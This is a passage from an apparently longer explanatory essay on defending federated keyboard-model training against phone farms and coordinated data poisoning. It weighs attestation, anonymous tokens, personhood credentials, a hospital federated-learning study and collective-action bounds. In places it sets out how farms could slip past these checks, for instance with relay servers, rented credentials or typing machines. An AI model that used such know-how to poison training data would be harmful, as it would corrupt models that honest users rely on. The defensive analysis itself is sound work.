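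A newer feature, device recall, lets a developer attach three yes-or-no values to a phone. The values survive if the owner reinstalls the app or resets the phone. They remain stored for three years after the developer last reads or changes them, according to Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)*. A developer could use the values to mark a farm's phones, but would first have to identify those phones some other way.

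Device recall might be more useful for enforcing participation limits. In the design Eichner and colleagues described, each phone logs its own contributions. If that log is part of the app's data, resetting the phone would presumably erase it, and the phone could contribute again. Device recall could prevent this by storing a value that survives the reset. It is unclear whether Gboard uses device recall this way.

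Apple's App Attest provides a risk metric covering 30 days, which Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes as an approximate count of the separate attestations that one device has produced for one app. A high count may mean that the phone is acting as a broker. A thread on Apple's developer forum, *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, explains that such a phone runs the genuine app to obtain attestations and passes them to illegitimate copies on other devices. An ordinary farm phone produces attestations only for itself, so its count should look normal.

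All three features make it harder to pass off one phone as several, but they don't hinder a farm in which each phone acts as only one phone.

### Accounts, networks and deposits

A server could also limit how many phones contribute from one internet address or one neighbourhood. If it allowed 20 phones per address, a farm of 1,100 would need 55 addresses. Farms on social media already pay for relay servers that disguise where their phones are, so the limit would mostly add an expense that farms can now avoid in federated learning. A farm could also spread its phones across its workers' homes.

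Such limits would affect many honest users. Mobile networks and universities often put large numbers of users behind one address. Speakers of a small language may live in a handful of villages, so a limit on location would restrict them more than a farm that had spread out its phones. Internet addresses also identify people unreliably. Douceur warned in 2002 that a system using them depends on how other organisations allocate them, and that an unrelated change, such as a privacy feature that varies a device's address, could undermine the system.

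Requiring an account that is at least a year old would force a new farm to wait or to buy old accounts. But one person can own several accounts, and an account's age does not show who uses it now. The requirement would also bring back the login that the 2019 system was designed to avoid.

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) proposes combining device attestation with a deposit from each participant. Nobody has yet implemented its architecture. If the deposit were $10, a farm with 1,100 phones would have to tie up $11,000, which it would get back unless it was caught. Honest users would also have to put down $10 to help improve their keyboard, and few would bother, so the farm's share of the remaining participants could rise.

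### Anonymous tokens

A server can limit how often someone contributes without learning who they are. The usual method is a token with a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. In one version, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising any number to the power e, raising the result to the power d, and taking the remainder after division by N gives back the original number.

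The phone first proves to the issuer that it qualifies for a token, for instance through attestation. It then picks a random token number t and a random masking number r, and sends the issuer

t · rᵉ

The issuer signs this by raising it to the power d, which gives

(t · rᵉ)ᵈ = tᵈ · r

The phone divides by r to get tᵈ, the issuer's signature on t. When the phone later contributes, it presents t and tᵈ. The server can verify the signature and check that nobody has used t before, but even the issuer cannot tell which phone received it. The issuer limits contributions by giving each phone or account only a certain number of tokens per month.

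Apple has used a version of these tokens since 2022 to spare iPhone owners some of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The Internet Engineering Task Force standardized them in 2024 under the name Privacy Pass. No public evidence shows whether Gboard's training uses such tokens.

Tokens would let Google require an account without linking it to anyone's contribution. But they limit only what the issuer counts. A farm with 1,100 phones gets 1,100 tokens if the issuer gives one to each genuine phone, and needs 1,100 accounts to get that many if the issuer gives one to each account. Blind signatures also make it hard to detect when tokens are traded, because they hide who originally received each one.

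### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a distinct real person without revealing who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed credentials under this name in 2024. They set two main requirements: an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace how a person uses it, even if the issuer cooperates with the services that accept it.

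In a typical design, the issuer checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential, perhaps by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris. The person's phone then holds a secret key that the issuer has certified. For each service, the phone calculates a pseudonym from the key and the service's name, and proves that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. A person always has the same pseudonym at a given service, but different services cannot link that person's pseudonyms to each other.

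For federated learning, the phone could use the name of the training run instead of the service's name. The server could then reject a second contribution from the same person, whichever phone it came from, but could not link that person's contributions across runs.

The next table shows how a per-person limit could affect a farm with 1,100 phones and 20 workers. It uses the 17.8 million uploads to Google's Japanese model and a phrase that appears in one in a million examples from honest users and in every example from the farm. The number of workers and the share of people with credentials are invented.

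| Rule | Farm's share of contributions | Farm's share of examples with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| One contribution per phone | 0.0062% | 98% |
| One per person, and every honest user has a credential | 0.00011% | 53% |
| One per person, but only a tenth of honest users have one | 0.0011% | 92% |
| The same, and the farm rents 1,100 credentials | 0.062% | 99.8% |

If everyone had a credential and nobody lent theirs out, the farm's overall share would fall to 1/55 of what it was. But for very rare phrases, even 20 people can compete with the few honest users who type them.

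In the last row, where only a tenth of honest users have credentials, the requirement would reduce the farm's share only if the farm could obtain fewer than 110 credentials. With more than 110, the farm's share would rise, because the benefit of excluding honest users would outweigh the difficulty of finding people.

Credentials might be cheap to rent, because someone who lends theirs to a farm loses only their tiny influence on a keyboard model. People would be more careful about handing over the key if the same credential also gave access to their bank, but the farm could instead ask them to approve one anonymous contribution, and the privacy protection would hide this from every other service. Revoking the credential everywhere as a punishment would require the kind of tracing that the proposal is meant to prevent.

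A person with credentials from three issuers could count as three people, unless the issuers compared their records. If there were only one issuer, it could exclude people from every service that required its credential.

World ID, a system launched in 2023 that scans people's irises, is the best-known attempt to give each person one digital identity. Regulators in several countries have restricted it over its handling of biometric data. No public evidence shows that any keyboard company requires a personhood credential for training.

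### A test with hospitals

Checking identities is much easier when the participants are institutions. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested a system that admits only licensed hospitals. A licensing board or health ministry checks each hospital and signs a credential for it. A program on a blockchain (a shared public record) tracks which hospitals have valid credentials. In every round, each hospital records a hash of its update on the blockchain and sends the update itself to the server, which combines only updates whose hashes came from authorised hospitals.

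The researchers divided records of 546,028 admissions to a single hospital system among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients died in hospital. From the tenth round on, fake hospitals joined the training. In the attack most similar to a farm, they followed the normal training procedure on real records but reversed the labels, so that patients who had died counted as survivors.

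The table gives the probability that the resulting model assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Server's method | 5 fake hospitals (33% of participants) | 10 fake hospitals (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

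With the identity check, the model performed about as well as it did without an attack, even when 60 per cent of the participants were fake. FoolsGold also did well here because the fake hospitals resembled each other. In another test, five fake hospitals sent random updates and varied them individually, and the score under FoolsGold fell to 0.464.

The identity check did not help against real hospitals that reversed their own labels. When the largest hospital did this, the average score over three runs fell to 0.746, although two of the runs were hardly affected. The average fell to 0.411 when the two largest did it. Combining the check with the median kept the score at about 0.89 in both cases, because one or two hospitals out of ten are a small minority.

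Tertulino and colleagues excluded such insiders from their formal threat model, along with dishonest issuers, attempts to infer private data from updates, and attempts to overload the blockchain. They tested only attacks that made the model worse overall, not ones that changed its behaviour in a few chosen cases.

The study supports checking identities where a public authority already licenses the participants. Keyboard users have no such licence, and a phone farm that obtained credentials for its workers would be in the same position as the dishonest hospitals. The median would also work less well for a keyboard because it would suppress unusual but honest language.

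Recording updates on the blockchain would also be expensive at this scale. At the prices the researchers assume, recording one update costs about $2.81 on the main Ethereum network or 1.4 cents on a cheaper network connected to it. Recording all 17.8 million uploads to the Japanese model would therefore cost about $50 million on the main network or $250,000 on the cheaper one. The researchers note that ordinary digital certificates would exclude fake hospitals just as well, as long as the members trust whoever runs the server.

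### Can a phone prove that a person typed the text?

Several people have tried to verify human activity without identifying anyone. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) describes one such system for personal computers. A small program, protected from any malware in the operating system, monitors the keyboard and mouse directly. Before sending an email, an application requests a signed statement from this program, which signs only if somebody has recently pressed a key or used the mouse. The signature covers the entire message, so malware cannot attach it to a different message.

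Malware can still wait until the owner types something and then request a signature for its own message. The system limits such requests by issuing at most one signature per second. In simulations based on the activity of 328 volunteers at Intel, the system stopped 92 per cent of the spam that had passed an ordinary filter, without blocking any legitimate email.

A similar program on a phone could make some farms more expensive to run. If it read signals directly from the touchscreen, it could reject text that a script had inserted or typed with simulated taps, so the operator would need machines that press the screen or people who type.

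Typing machines would pass, because the program can detect a touch but not what caused it. Gummadi and colleagues assume that the computer's owner does not build special input hardware, which is reasonable when the owner is a victim of malware. But a phone farm's operator owns the phones and has a strong incentive to build such hardware.

Paid workers would pass even more easily, since they really are people typing. *Not-a-Bot* states that it does nothing about harmful traffic that somebody creates by hand. Suppose a farm wanted 100 ten-word sentences on each of 1,100 phones. At 30 words a minute, this would take about 610 hours of typing, or roughly $1,800 at $3 an hour. (All these figures are invented except the number of phones.)

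*Glimmers* (Lie and Maniatis, 2017) proposed a more thorough check, using a federated keyboard as the main example. In the example, a user named Alice wants to exaggerate the popularity of her political views. Her value should be between 0 and 1, but she sends 538. The server cannot detect this because a privacy mask hides her contribution.

A Glimmer is a small program in a protected part of Alice's device. It checks her contribution against private evidence from the device, then masks and signs the contribution. The server accepts only signed contributions and never sees the evidence. An independent organisation could inspect the program in advance and publish its hash, so Alice could confirm which version was running.

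The simplest check would reject 538 because it is out of range. A stricter one would compare the contribution with the keys Alice had pressed and their timing. Lie and Maniatis point out that she would then have to produce keyboard activity that supported her false values. Farm workers produce such activity anyway, so their contributions would match it.

A Glimmer could be more useful against farms if it examined a phone's overall use. Lie and Maniatis suggest checking a device's location history to validate photographs of places. A keyboard's Glimmer could similarly check whether a phone travels, receives calls and contains varied conversations, and tell the server only whether it seems to be somebody's everyday phone. A farm would then have to imitate everyday use on 1,100 phones or find people to carry them.

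This would probably raise a farm's costs more than any other check on the phone itself, but it would also misjudge some honest users. A person who rarely leaves home and mostly writes to one relative might look like a farm worker. The operator could also study the rules and adapt to them. Lie and Maniatis suggest that a service could encrypt its rules to keep them secret, but then users and independent inspectors could not read them either. Google's new training system instead publishes the programs that may process users' data.

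*Glimmers* is a proposal from 2017 and does not report a deployed system.

### What these checks cost honest users

Blind signatures and personhood credentials would let a server enforce a per-person limit while keeping users anonymous, as the 2019 system did. However, someone has to decide who qualifies, and every method leaves out some honest people.

| Requirement | Honest people it may exclude or misjudge | Information it requires |
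|---|---|---|
| Strict Play Integrity verdict | Owners of old phones and users of alternative operating systems | The state of the phone |
| Device recall | Buyers of used phones with an old mark | Up to three marks from the phone's past |
| Limit per network or area | Families, students and small communities | An internet address or location |
| Old account | New users and people without an account | The account, at least when the issuer checks it |
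| Personhood credential | People without accepted documents and those who refuse a biometric scan | Proof of identity for the issuer, a pseudonym for the server |
| Private check of daily use | People with unusual habits | Extensive private data, which stays on the phone |

For example, an owner may install an alternative operating system because the manufacturer no longer provides updates. The phone then fails Google's stricter verdicts, even if the new system is more secure. For device recall, Google advises developers to consider ignoring or resetting old values because phones change hands. Otherwise, a farm could sell its marked phones, and the buyers would be penalized for what the farm did.

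If a mother and two children share a phone, a limit per phone gives the three of them the weight of one person. A limit per person would be fairer in principle, but the keyboard would have to track who typed each sentence. Each of them would have to identify themselves before typing, and the phone would keep a more revealing record than it does now.

These exclusions would also make the model learn less from people with old or shared phones, whose language may differ from that of people with new ones.

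### When real people coordinate

Even a perfect limit per person would not stop 1,100 people from agreeing to type the same phrase on their own phones. Researchers in algorithmic collective action study such groups, often with sympathy. *Sync or Sink* mentions delivery drivers who coordinate to earn more and fans who promote their favourite artist, but notes that people could use the same methods maliciously.

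The same mathematics applies to volunteers as to a farm, but volunteers make mistakes. *Sync or Sink* repeated the résumé experiment of Hardt and colleagues, but had some members of the group insert the wrong character and choose a random label. A group that controlled 0.5 per cent of the data succeeded almost every time when nobody made mistakes, but its success rate fell below 60 per cent with enough mistakes.

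A smaller group could do better than a larger one if a smaller share of its members made mistakes. A group with 0.25 per cent of the data and 10 per cent of its members making mistakes outperformed a group with 0.5 per cent of the data and 40 per cent making mistakes. A farm that gives every phone the same script avoids most of these mistakes, so it should have more influence than an equally large group of fans who have to explain the plan to each other.

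Groups can also get in each other's way. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the earlier bound on a group's success to any number of groups. For a perfect model, their result simplifies to

S ≥ 1 − uΔ · (1 − A)/α − v · (A − α − β)/α

α is the group's share of the data, A is the combined share of all the groups, and β is the share of other groups that want the same label. As before, Δ is the honest favourite's lead over that label. u limits how often honest users produce the group's signal, and v limits how often the groups produce each other's signals.

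Suppose 1,100 fans of one singer and 1,100 fans of another both want their favourite's name to follow the same phrase. If all their examples contain that phrase, v and the last term are both 1, so neither group has any guarantee of success. If the phrases they use overlap in at most a tenth of either group's examples, the last term is 0.1. For a phrase that honest Japanese users type once in a million examples, the guarantee would then be about 88 per cent instead of 98.

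In this version, another group with the same goal neither weakens nor strengthens the guarantee. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* allows for the possibility that other groups' data can weaken or reinforce a group's signal. Several fan clubs that never speak to each other could therefore have the same kind of combined effect as one farm, and a server could not distinguish the two cases from the data alone.

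Other criteria might separate a farm from a legitimate group if the data cannot. The table applies four such criteria to invented cases, in which the farm has 20 workers and everyone else uses their own phone.

| Case | Do they disguise their purpose? | Paid? | Phones per person | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A farm types a brand name for an advertiser | Yes | Yes | 55 | Hidden advertising |
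| An employer has 1,100 staff type the same brand name | Yes | Yes | 1 | Hidden advertising |
| Fans type the title of a new album to get it suggested | Partly, since they do not need to write it so often | No | 1 | Probably slight |
| A language institute pays 1,100 people to write in their dialect | No | Yes | 1 | Better suggestions for speakers of the dialect |

Payment is a poor criterion because it would rule out the language institute. Deception is a better criterion for the farm, but it could also rule out the fans, who type words they would not otherwise have typed. A rule against insincere typing would be impossible to enforce and would prohibit a lot of harmless behaviour.

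The number of phones per person is the only one of the four that a server could limit without judging what people write or why. Such a limit also has a plausible justification, since most people would accept that owning 55 phones should not give someone 55 times as much say in what a keyboard suggests. It would greatly reduce the farm's influence but not that of the fans, the dialect speakers or the employer's staff, although the staff would affect users as much as a farm of 1,100 phones does today.

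To deal with the employer, Google would have to judge the suggestions themselves. It could, for example, stop the keyboard from ever completing a neutral phrase such as "a cup of" with a brand name. That rule would work equally well against farms, employers and fans, without identifying anyone. But it would also overrule honest users who type the brand name, and Google would have to decide which phrases count as neutral.
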